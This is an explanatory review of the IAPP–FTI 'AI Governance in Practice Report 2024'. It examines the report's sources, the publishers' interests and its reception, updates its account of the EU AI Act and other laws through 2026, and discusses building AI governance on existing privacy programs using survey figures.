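# The IAPP–FTI Consulting "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024"

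## What the report is, what it rests on and how it was received

In June 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and the consultancy FTI Consulting published the *AI Governance in Practice Report 2024*, a 70-page guide for people who build or run AI governance programs. It covers the laws and voluntary frameworks that apply to AI, the main risks of building or buying it, and the measures companies take against those risks.

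The IAPP, a not-for-profit body for people who work in privacy and data protection, was founded in 2000. FTI is a listed advisory firm. In its press release for the report, FTI Consulting (2024) reported more than 8,000 employees in 33 countries and territories and revenue of $3.49 billion in 2023. Its technology segment, which advises clients on data in legal and regulatory matters, did FTI's share of the work.

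Joe Jones, Ashley Casovan and Uzma Chaudhry signed the executive summary for the IAPP, and Nina Bryant, Luisa Resmerita and Michael Spadea signed it for FTI. The IAPP's web page for the report credits only the three IAPP signatories (Casovan, Jones and Chaudhry, 2024). The imprint gives the month but not the day. FTI's press release is dated 4 June, the day an IAPP conference on AI governance opened in Brussels.

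### Terms

Casovan and colleagues define AI governance as the combination of principles, laws, policies, processes, standards and other tools that people apply to AI, from its design to its use. This definition covers both a European regulation and a company's spreadsheet of its chatbots. Most of the advice concerns the narrower idea of an AI governance program, which consists of the roles, policies, assessments and records that one organization maintains to govern its AI.

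The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" uses the definition of "AI system" in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. An AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input what to produce, which might be a prediction, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision, and the result can affect the physical world or a digital setting. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. For example, a model that learned from past loans which applicants tend to repay makes inferences in this sense, unlike a formula that a programmer wrote out in full.

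The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" also includes a breakdown from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which an AI system consists of data, a model, an output and a context. Context matters for governance because the same model might sort holiday photographs in one system and job applications in another.

A provider is the organization that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, often one bought from a provider. The report does not formally define either term, and it switches between "provider", "developer" and "vendor". The distinction matters because the EU AI Act places most of its requirements on providers of high-risk systems (those in categories with the heaviest duties short of a ban, such as credit scoring) and a smaller set on deployers. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring tool is a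 deployer, but it is also a provider if it builds the tool itself. The report advises organizations to work out which role they have and then design their purchasing around it, with evaluations and contract terms that keep them from taking on extra liability.

### Structure

The report has nine parts. Part I introduces AI systems, the sources of AI governance and the main elements of a governance program. Parts II to VIII each cover one "challenge": data; privacy and data protection; transparency, explainability and interpretability; bias, discrimination and fairness; security and robustness; AI safety; and copyright. Part IX covers third-party assurance, in which an outsider evaluates an AI system or the organization behind it. The one-page conclusion recommends that organizations adapt their existing risk processes.

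Each of the seven middle parts opens with the problem it addresses, goes on to "Law and policy considerations" and ends with "Implementing AI governance". Company examples and quotations appear in boxes alongside the text.

The four-page section on copyright is a short example of the report's approach. It begins with what copyright protects and why generative AI strains it. The legal pages compare fair use in the United States and Singapore with fair dealing in Britain, then outline the arguments in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. The practical page covers opt-outs from web scraping, caution about liability, technical guardrails such as content filters, and the EU's requirements on copyright policies and summaries of training data. A box describes Microsoft's promise to take on liability when commercial customers of its Copilot assistant face infringement claims, provided they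 keep the built-in filters on. The section gives a quick orientation and a list of options, but very little guidance on how to choose among them.

The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" devotes nine pages each to privacy, transparency and bias, but only five to security. It acknowledges that its themes overlap and that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Its clearest example is bias. To test whether a system treats groups fairly, an organization often needs the same sensitive personal data that privacy law requires it to keep to a minimum.

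### Evidence

The report is better described as a desk review than as the "In-Depth Study" of the state of global AI governance that FTI Consulting announced. The authors gathered laws, official guidance, standards, articles and companies' own publications, and arranged them by theme. They present no survey or fieldwork of their own and do not test any measure they recommend. The report has no method section, so readers cannot tell how the authors chose the laws, the companies or the people they quote.

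The word "study" fits an earlier joint publication, the *Privacy and AI Governance Report* by Koerner and Frazier, better than it fits the 2024 report. The earlier report drew on interviews across six industries in North America, Europe and Asia, and on workshops and interactive survey sessions, according to FTI for Law Firms' summary (2023).

The few figures in the 2024 report come from other sources. The count of 167 documents setting out AI principles is from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. Two percentages, one on reliance on third-party AI and one on the use of privacy staff, come from the IAPP's 2023 survey, which LaLonde and Kanthasamy wrote up in *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*. A chart shows global private investment in AI rising from $4 billion in 2013 to $94 billion in 2021. Its data end more than two years before publication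 and before the release of ChatGPT, so they do not cover the generative AI boom that prompted much of the text.

The AI Governance in Practice Report 2024 cites a finding by Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software, to show that complaint channels are still uncommon. Trustible looked at 100 "random organizations" in 2023 and found that three offered individuals a way to appeal. The report does not explain what population Trustible sampled or what counted as an appeals process. Even with a properly random sample, three in 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. That range still supports calling such channels uncommon, but the figure is too weak to serve as a benchmark.

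All six boxes labelled "Industry example" concern Meta, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, and Meta appears in five of them. Most of the links in these boxes lead to the companies' own pages. These firms build large models, but many readers will work for a hospital, an insurer or a retailer that buys a finished tool, and they will find little to copy in the examples.

Quotations make up much of the rest. There are 28, from 22 named people, and they range from a sentence or two to a full page. Christina Montgomery of IBM appears four times. Eight of the 22 work for the publishers, and one of them, Joe Jones, is also one of the six signatories.

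| Employer | Number | Commentators |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP | 4 | Caitlin Fennessy, J. Trevor Hughes, Joe Jones, Isabelle Roccia |
| FTI | 4 | Tim de Sousa, Amber Gosney, Scott Margolis, Dera Nevin |
| Companies that build or use AI | 5 | Julie Brill (Microsoft), Barbara Cosgrove (Workday), Caroline Louveaux (Mastercard), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Vishal Parmar (British Airways) |
| Firms that sell governance software, audits or legal advice | 3 | Andrew Gamino-Cheong (Trustible), Cathy O'Neil (ORCAA), Dominique Shelton Leipzig (Mayer Brown) |
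| Public bodies and legislature | 4 | Tim Clement-Jones (House of Lords), Kate Jones (UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum), Samuel Levine (US Federal Trade Commission), Denise Wong (Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority) |
| University and nonprofit | 2 | Miranda Bogen (Center for Democracy and Technology), Brent Mittelstadt (University of Oxford) |

Testimony like this is good evidence of what regulators and companies planned or did. Levine ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, so his page on enforcement priorities is a first-hand statement of what the agency meant to pursue in 2024. Louveaux's remarks show that Mastercard was exploring synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as a way to get fair results from AI without collecting more sensitive information, but she doesn't say whether it worked. Cosgrove explains that Workday gives customers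 fact sheets on its AI features, including, where relevant, how it assessed them for bias, but doesn't report what the assessments found.

The quotations cannot show how common a practice is or whether it reduces harm, and the speakers are not a representative sample. None of them describes a governance measure that their own organization tried and dropped. This is unsurprising, since they speak under their employers' names, but a newcomer would learn most from such cases. Some of the claims also serve the speakers' interests. For example, Gamino-Cheong, Trustible's co-founder, asserts without giving figures that organizations with structured AI governance already have a competitive advantage.

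### The publishers' interests

Both publishers earn money from the activity they recommend. FTI Consulting sells AI governance services, and its services page warns that a growing body of draft laws and standards can be "challenging for organisations pioneering with AI", then offers a risk-based approach and a robust, scalable framework for use across jurisdictions. The report's introductory part has nearly the same passage, without the offer of FTI's help. It is unclear which text came first. To download the report from FTI Technology's page (2024), readers must fill in a contact form, which has an option to receive marketing and appears next to a link to those services. FTI also sells IQ.AI, a suite of AI tools for legal and regulatory work. Corporate Compliance Insights (2024) covered its launch in October 2024.

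The IAPP sells membership, training, conference places and certification. Its certificate for AI governance professionals, the AIGP, requires an exam whose subjects include governance structures, risk management across the AI life cycle, bias and regulation, according to *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), a paper that tested language models on it. Those subjects also make up much of the report's table of contents. Hughes, the IAPP's president, calls for professionalizing the field in his quotation, and the pages on assurance link to the certificate. The IAPP's infographic on its 2023 survey (2023) gives the address for the AIGP just below the finding that 33% named a lack of professional training and certification as a challenge.

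This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it suggests that any errors would tend to favor more governance, more specialists and more outside help. The executive summary calls for organizations to prioritize AI governance now, yet the report never estimates what a program costs or discusses which organizations could manage with very little. However, it also points readers to free toolkits and repeatedly recommends reusing existing privacy and risk processes over building new ones, which a consultancy that cared only about fees would not do.

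### Reception

Much of the attention the report received came from its publishers. FTI announced in its press release that a panel in Brussels on 4 June would discuss the report, with Resmerita among the speakers. The IAPP's list of speakers for the conference includes four of the outside commentators (Bogen, Gamino-Cheong, Kate Jones and Montgomery) but not Resmerita. The IAPP wrote in its recap that more than 600 people attended, but it did not mention the report.

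FTI sponsored another IAPP conference that September, and FTI Technology (2024) advertised that Margolis would present insights from the report there. The two organizations also planned a webcast, *Implementing Third-Party AI Tools*, to expand on the report's advice about vendors.

An infographic followed in the same month. On its page for *At-a-Glance* (2024), the IAPP promises "key data points", but the infographic itself (2024) contains no data. It lists a few practical approaches to each of the seven challenges. For security, for example, it lists red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Descriptions that credit the 2024 report with benchmarking data are also wrong. The titles are easy to confuse because the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), for which the IAPP used a survey, has "AI Governance in Practice Report 2025" as its running header.

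Outside the two publishers, BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, posted a notice titled *IAPP Releases AI Governance in Practice Report 2024* on 13 June 2024. Werner (2024) calls the report "an essential resource", summarizes it without criticism and closes by offering the firm's audit experts. Werner also states as fact that structured governance gives organizations a competitive edge. The nearest support in the report is Gamino-Cheong's remark, which is a software vendor's opinion.

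The State Bar of Texas (2024) lists the report in its online Knowledge Center, but the listing is closer to advertising than to a professional body's endorsement. When the center opened, Lead Marvels (2018), the marketing company behind it, described it as a library of vendor-sponsored white papers that would bring advertisers sales leads. McConnico (2018), writing on the bar's blog, also called the material vendor-sponsored. FTI has a vendor profile on the State Bar of Texas site.

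Searches of the web and of preprint and medical databases found no independent critical review of the report and no citation of it in a scholarly or official document. Those databases cover few law and management journals, so citations may exist in journals they miss. The report has received favourable notices, but nobody outside its two publishers appears to have publicly checked whether it describes the law correctly or whether its advice works.

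## Working out which laws and standards apply

An organization has to know which rules bind it before it can design a governance program. To help with this, the IAPP report provides a one-page list of 29 "AI governance efforts" in five classes. Only ten are classed as laws and regulations. The others don't bind companies directly, although some gain force when a statute or contract refers to them.

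| Class | Entries | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | 5 | OECD AI Principles | None of their own, but governments draw on them when they write laws |
| Laws and regulations | 10 | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law | Binding on everyone within their scope, from the date they apply |
| AI frameworks | 5 | AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary |
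| Declarations and voluntary commitments | 3 | Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 | Political promises |
| Standards efforts | 6 | European standards for the EU AI Act | Voluntary, but some can help a company prove that it complies with a law |

The classes overlap in practice. For example, Colorado's 2024 AI law refers deployers to the NIST framework as a model for their risk programs, which gives a voluntary document some legal weight. In the EU, a system that conforms to a "harmonized" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Other standards don't create this presumption, so the report's general remark that standards can demonstrate compliance needs some qualification.

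The report explains the difference between binding and voluntary sources but doesn't apply it consistently. The chapter on transparency uses the word "requires" for the NIST framework, which is voluntary. The list also includes the Digital India Act among the laws. It labels two other entries "proposed" but not this one, although the Indian government had not introduced a bill by June 2024.

### Starting from risk and role

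The report advises organizations to narrow the list by starting from their own "AI risk profile". It sorts risks into four kinds: legal and regulatory, financial, reputational, and harm to individuals and society. It doesn't explain how to draw up a profile, but one workable method is to list, for each AI system, what it decides, whom it affects and in which countries, and who built it.

Who built an AI system matters because providers and deployers have different duties. According to a survey figure in the IAPP report, more than 70% of organizations rely at least somewhat on third-party AI, which means many readers will be deployers of much of the AI they use.

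Suppose an American retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants and uses it in Ohio and Ireland. In Ireland, the GDPR covers the applicants' data, and the EU AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. In Ohio, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans the retailer from discriminating in employment. The report cites Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guidance that an employer can be liable even if another company designed or runs the tool. The commission, which enforces Title VII, took that guidance off its website in January 2025, but the statute still applies.

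The report doesn't mention that, under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system it didn't build, for example by putting its own name on a vendor's product or substantially modifying it. A retailer that rebrands a vendor's recruitment tool for its franchisees could therefore take on the vendor's duties.

### The EU AI Act's categories

The report covers the EU AI Act at greater length than any other AI law. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

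The report mentions that the EU's AI Act bans some practices, but the only one it identifies, in a box on impact assessments, is real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. An employer considering software that monitors the mood of call-center staff would need that list.

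A system can be high-risk because of how it is used, such as to sort CVs, score exams or decide who gets a loan (Annex III of the Act lists these uses). It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot (Annex I lists the product laws). The report describes what providers of high-risk systems must do: keep technical documentation and logs, write instructions for use, make the system accurate and secure, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements. However, the report doesn't list the high-risk uses, so a reader can't classify a system from it alone.

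Some Annex III systems fall outside the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' reach or capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, test it with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or tampering.

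A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 2, which the report uses to illustrate the size of modern models, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold. Only training counts toward the total, so a deployer can't exceed the threshold by using a model heavily.

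The report often writes "GPAI systems" where the Act regulates general-purpose *models*. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model provides a system, and the duties for general-purpose models normally stay with the model's developer.

Part IV of the report also wrongly limits the duty to publish a summary of training content to providers of models with systemic risk. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page contains no such limit, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary. This includes providers that release their models under a free license, because their exemption covers only other parts of the article. Part VIII of the report describes the duty without this limit but doesn't mention the conflict with Part IV. A small model developer that relied on Part IV would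 have missed an obligation that began on 2 August 2025.

The report also mistakenly describes Article 10 as a provision that "permits" providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The Act requires them to do so.

### The timetable now in force

The report gives no dates for the Act's duties. This is partly understandable, since the EU only signed the Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July, according to europeansources.info. But the report links to the Parliament's text, which already set out the intervals: six months after entry into force for the bans, a year for general-purpose models and two years for most other rules.

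Any timetable from 2024 would now be wrong for high-risk systems, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the duties for those systems. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
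| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
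| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I |

The delay happened mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. They published the first harmonized standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

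The delay gives companies more time to prepare, and it may also exempt some systems from the high-risk duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This also holds for later units of the unchanged model. A deployer should ask its vendor when the current version first went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

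The report omits the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applies to nearly every reader because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever their risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, so organizations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Omnibus also eases the conflict between privacy and bias testing that the report describes. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to providers of other systems and models, and to deployers, such as an employer that wants to test a recruitment tool for ethnic bias. An organization may process this data only if doing so is necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not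 be enough. It must not give any other party access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

### Laws and bodies that have changed

The list's entry for US Executive Order 14110 is the most likely to mislead. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and it also features in the report's chapters on transparency, security and safety. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, so its requirement that developers report safety tests to the federal government and its threshold of 10^26 operations no longer have legal effect. The report also wrongly states that the order required watermarks on AI-generated content. The order told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labeling, but did not impose a general duty on companies.

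Canada's AI and Data Act never became law because the bill containing it, C-27, died when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025. The report suggests that companies might commission audits in advance because the bill would let a minister order one, but that reason no longer applies.

Colorado passed its AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. The Act sets duties for developers and deployers of AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and left a dispute over the law's content for its 2026 session. A company with customers or staff in Colorado should work from the current statute rather than rely on the 2024 bill or its original start date.

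The EU Product Liability Directive, which the report lists as proposed, is now law. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The directive makes the technical records that the report recommends more important for providers, because courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses.

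The British and US AI safety institutes still exist under other names. The British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would focus on serious security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither is likely to be a good source of general guidance on fairness.

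### Copyright after 2024

The report's copyright chapter appeared before any US court had decided whether training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. The chapter discusses the *New York Times* suit against OpenAI and *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors over the use of their books, but neither case has settled the question.

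Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

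"Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims received final approval in July 2026. The same article covers the most important appeal so far, in which the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision doesn't settle whether training generative AI is fair use. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation" (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

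These rulings support the report's advice to record where training data came from. Anthropic won on the question of training but still paid $1.5 billion over how it obtained the books. The report's advice that commercial users "may avoid" generative AI providers for fear of liability is less helpful, because it gives buyers no way to tell a risky provider from a safer one. A buyer could start by asking how the provider acquired its data and whether it will cover infringement claims.

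### Cybersecurity and management standards

The report describes the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, as having five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This was already out of date when the report was published, because NIST had added a sixth function, "govern", in version 2.0 on 26 February 2024. "Govern" covers policy, roles, oversight and supply-chain risk, and is the function closest to the report's subject.

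The omission of ISO/IEC 42001 is more serious. This international standard, published in December 2023, requires an organization to manage AI through policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for improvement. An outside auditor can certify an organization against it. The number "42001" appears nowhere in the IAPP report. Part IX only links to the standard's catalogue page from a passage about quality-management systems, so anyone reading on paper would miss it. Most entries under "Standards efforts" are committees, hubs or programs rather than standards a company could adopt.

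Colorado's 2024 law names ISO/IEC 42001 alongside the NIST framework. In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help a company organize its work, but it does not carry the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonized standard.

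## Assigning responsibility and building on a privacy program

An organization that knows which rules apply to it still has to decide who will do the work. The IAPP report divides that work into three levels. Enterprise governance covers the organization as a whole, product governance covers each AI system, and operational governance covers systems in daily use. The report lists 18 things to produce across the three levels, most of them documents or standing procedures.

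| Level | What the organization produces |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | An operating model that sets out roles and responsibilities for AI risk; a compliance assessment that shows how mature the program is and what to fix first; records that demonstrate compliance; policies and procedures; a routine for tracking new law |
| Product | An impact assessment before development or deployment; quality management within software development; a framework of risks and controls; conformity assessments and declarations; technical documentation, including instructions for use; a plan for monitoring the product after launch; checks on vendors |
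| Operational | Performance monitoring; measures for transparency and human oversight; incident plans; communication with staff and outsiders; training; a review of skills and job requirements |

At the enterprise level, a retailer that buys a recruitment tool might make the head of human resources responsible for it and write a policy on AI in hiring. At the product level, the retailer would assess the tool's impact on applicants and check the vendor before signing a contract. At the operational level, it would decide whom recruiters should call if the tool fails and train them to overrule bad rankings. The operating model also needs to give someone the authority to switch the tool off, or an incident plan will be of little use.

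The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" lists the 18 items in no particular order, sets no minimum, and doesn't separate items for providers from items for deployers. For a high-risk tool, the retailer needs the vendor's instructions and evidence of compliance, but it can leave the conformity assessment, technical documentation and post-launch monitoring plan to the vendor. A small deployer could reasonably start with a named owner for each tool, a short policy, a vendor check, a regular performance check and an incident contact.

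### Four privacy processes to reuse

The report's main advice on organization is to adapt existing structures, above all the privacy program. It identifies four processes that a company with such a program may already have: accountability, inventories, privacy by design and risk management.

Accountability means that particular people answer for particular decisions. A privacy program often has a committee of senior managers, rules for escalating serious risks and "privacy champions" who represent privacy in product teams. The same committee can take on AI if it gains members who understand the technology. The company would also have to rewrite the committee's mandate, since authority over personal data may not cover an AI system that produces a faulty sales forecast.

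Privacy by design means dealing with privacy while a system is still being planned. Companies do this with checkpoints that a project must pass before it moves on. The report suggests adding AI questions to the risk assessments at these checkpoints, AI controls to the existing catalogue of controls, and people responsible for AI to the list of approvers. The checks fit naturally into the four stages of the report's simplified AI life cycle (planning, design, development and deployment). A company that buys a finished tool controls only deployment, so its main checkpoint should come before the purchase.

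The report also recommends technical methods that privacy teams may already know. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. Federated learning trains a model across several sites without pooling their raw data.

Privacy teams already manage risk by assessing projects, checking vendors and handling incidents. The AI Governance in Practice Report 2024 recommends adding AI risks to the company-wide risk register alongside cybersecurity and other risks. It leaves open whether AI assessments should be part of privacy assessments or run alongside them.

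### From a data inventory to an AI inventory

An AI inventory, or AI register, is a maintained list of the AI systems an organization builds or uses. The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" treats it as a foundation of AI governance and models it on the personal-data inventory. Article 30 of the GDPR requires organizations, with some exceptions for small ones, to record why they process personal data, whose data they hold, who receives it and, where possible, when they will delete it. Some companies also record the legal basis for each use, the accuracy of the data and whether a process makes automated decisions.

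The report lists some features that data and AI inventories share, including a link to the software development process, regular updates by several people and a log of changes. It doesn't list the fields an AI inventory needs or explain how to fill them in. One workable method is to search the data inventory for activities that score, rank, predict or generate content, then ask the owner of each activity which software does this.

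Each AI system then gets its own row. This changes the unit of the list, because data inventories usually have one row per activity. "Recruitment" might be a single row in the data inventory but involve a CV ranker from one vendor and an interview transcriber from another. For the retailer's CV ranker, the result might look like this:

| Subject | Already in a good data inventory | Added for the AI inventory |
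|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recruiting store staff | Ranks applicants; a recruiter makes the decision |
| Data | CVs and contact details, with a deletion date | What the vendor used to train the model |
| Legal basis | The basis for handling applications | Whether it also covers using CVs to improve the model |
| Third parties | Vendor that processes the data | Provider's name, model and version |
| Responsibility | Head of human resources | Person who can suspend the tool |
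| Risk | Privacy assessment | Legal risk category, last bias test, next review |

The row on legal basis shows how the older inventory can save work. If the inventory records that applicants supplied their CVs for one vacancy, the company can see that training a model on those CVs would be a further use that needs its own check.

A search of the data inventory will miss AI that involves no personal data, such as a tool that forecasts demand for umbrellas. It will also miss tools that staff adopted without telling anyone. In the IAPP's 2023 survey, 57% of respondents who used AI reported a lack of control over its deployment in their organization. So a company also needs to look through purchases, software licenses and vendors' release notes. In AdExchanger's 2026 interview *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan of the IAPP describes how a routine update can add an AI chatbot to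 software a company already has.

### How far a privacy program can stretch

The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" argues that reusing a privacy program lets organizations move quickly, with little disruption, and that privacy leaders often have a direct line to chief executives and boards. The claim about speed is plausible, since amending a form takes less time than creating a department, but the report includes no measurements.

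The evidence on privacy professionals' access to senior leadership is mixed. The *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023* (IAPP, 2023) found that just over half of respondents reported directly to top executives, but 37% named the board's poor understanding of privacy as an obstacle to reporting on compliance. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* used a survey from the following year. Among organizations where privacy led AI governance, it found that the most senior person responsible for that work reported to the head of legal in 34% and to the chief executive in only 13%.

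The main objection to building AI governance on a privacy program is that many AI risks have little to do with personal data. A coding assistant can introduce security flaws, and a customer-service chatbot can invent a refund policy. Privacy reviewers mostly ask whether a company may use certain data and how it protects that data, so a system can pass their review and still give wrong answers.

Privacy staff may also lack the necessary technical skills. Checking whether a CV ranker disadvantages older applicants takes knowledge of statistics and access to the ranker's outputs, and a privacy lawyer may have neither. Koerner and Frazier found that organizations were struggling to obtain suitable technical tools, such as those for consistent bias detection. The IAPP's 2025 report acknowledges that some AI risks call for expertise in computer science and in managing model risk. It is less convincing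 when it counts "hallucinations", or confident false statements by a model, among the existing privacy and cybersecurity risks that current methods can handle, because a data inventory would not have caught the invented refund policy.

Some privacy programs are also too weak to build on. When the IAPP asked about obstacles to AI governance for the 2025 report, 26% of respondents said their organization had not implemented privacy by design effectively, and 20% said it did not understand how it processed personal data. Those organizations would need to fix their privacy programs first, so they would lose much of the time saved by building on them.

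### Where the report's figures come from

The "AI Governance in Practice Report 2024" supports its advice by stating that 73% of organizations use their existing privacy expertise to manage AI governance. The figure comes from a 2023 survey that the IAPP published with the professional services firm EY. The IAPP invited its members to answer 43 questions between May and July, and more than 500 people in over 50 countries responded.

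The IAPP published different figures from this survey. In an infographic, the IAPP (2024) reported that 63% of organizations had given their privacy function responsibility for AI governance and that the privacy function led it at 16%. The *IAPP-EY Privacy Governance Report 2023* and an IAPP (2023) press release both give the first figure as 57%. The 73% could be the sum of the 57% whose privacy teams took on additional responsibility and the 16% whose privacy teams led, but none of these documents confirms this, and the sum would conflict with the 63%.

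The 73% makes these figures look like stronger support than they are. Giving privacy staff a role in AI governance doesn't show that a company reused its privacy processes or that those processes worked. Privacy also wasn't far ahead of other functions. The IAPP found that 55% of organizations had involved legal and compliance teams and 50% had involved security.

The report's figure of "more than 70%" for reliance on third-party AI is easier to trace. The IAPP infographic gives 72%, but apparently only for organizations that already used AI, a condition the 2024 report omits.

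The earlier IAPP–FTI study provides better evidence of actual reuse. Koerner and Frazier combined interviews with sessions for 120 privacy leaders at an IAPP retreat in July 2022. According to the IAPP's later summary, more than half of the respondents who were designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy program, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Organizations that could explain their AI governance clearly also described close cooperation with privacy teams. However, the privacy leaders at the retreat were the people most likely to know of such cooperation, and the sessions took place four months before ChatGPT's release.

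Companies were reusing privacy assessments well before 2022. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance* cites a 2019 survey in which four in ten respondents used standard privacy risk assessments for AI-related privacy risks, while only 6% had developed AI-specific safeguards or guidelines. Reuse may therefore often reflect habit or a lack of alternatives.

### Does it matter which team leads?

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the IAPP produced with the governance software company Credo AI, contains the most detailed survey evidence on who runs AI governance. It draws on 671 responses from 45 countries and on case studies of seven companies. The IAPP published it in April 2025 but collected the survey answers in spring 2024, so they describe conditions around the time the 2024 report appeared.

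Of the respondents, 77% said their organizations were working on AI governance. The figure was near 90% for organizations that used AI and 30% for those that did not. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organizations, and legal and compliance teams had it in another 22%. IT led in 17%, data governance in 10%, ethics and compliance in 6% and security in 5%.

The IAPP also asked respondents how confident they were that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident. The figure was 67% where privacy teams led AI governance, 74% where ethics and compliance teams led it, and 36% where IT teams did. The report concludes that privacy and ethics teams are probably the better choice to lead.

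These figures can't support that conclusion. Respondents rated their own organizations, and nobody could have checked the ratings against actual compliance because none of the Act's duties applied yet. The IAPP sent its 2023 and 2025 governance surveys to its members, so the 2024 respondents were probably also mostly privacy professionals, many of them judging their own teams. In the AdExchanger interview, Casovan acknowledged that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

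The overall figure also includes the 23% of respondents who answered that the Act was "not in scope" for them. Excluding them raises overall confidence to 52 out of 77, or about 68%. The privacy-led figure would also rise without such organizations, but the IAPP doesn't give the number needed to calculate by how much. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore reflect a difference in the share of each group that the Act covers.

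The groups also differ in other ways. Organizations where ethics and compliance led had an average of 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 overall, and larger companies tend to have bigger budgets for AI governance. Organizations where IT led were less likely to use AI at all. The ethics and compliance group was also small, at 6% of organizations. This must be roughly 30, since the IAPP reports that security led in 24 organizations, which it rounds to 5%. Even if those 30 were a random sample, the 74% would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 86%.

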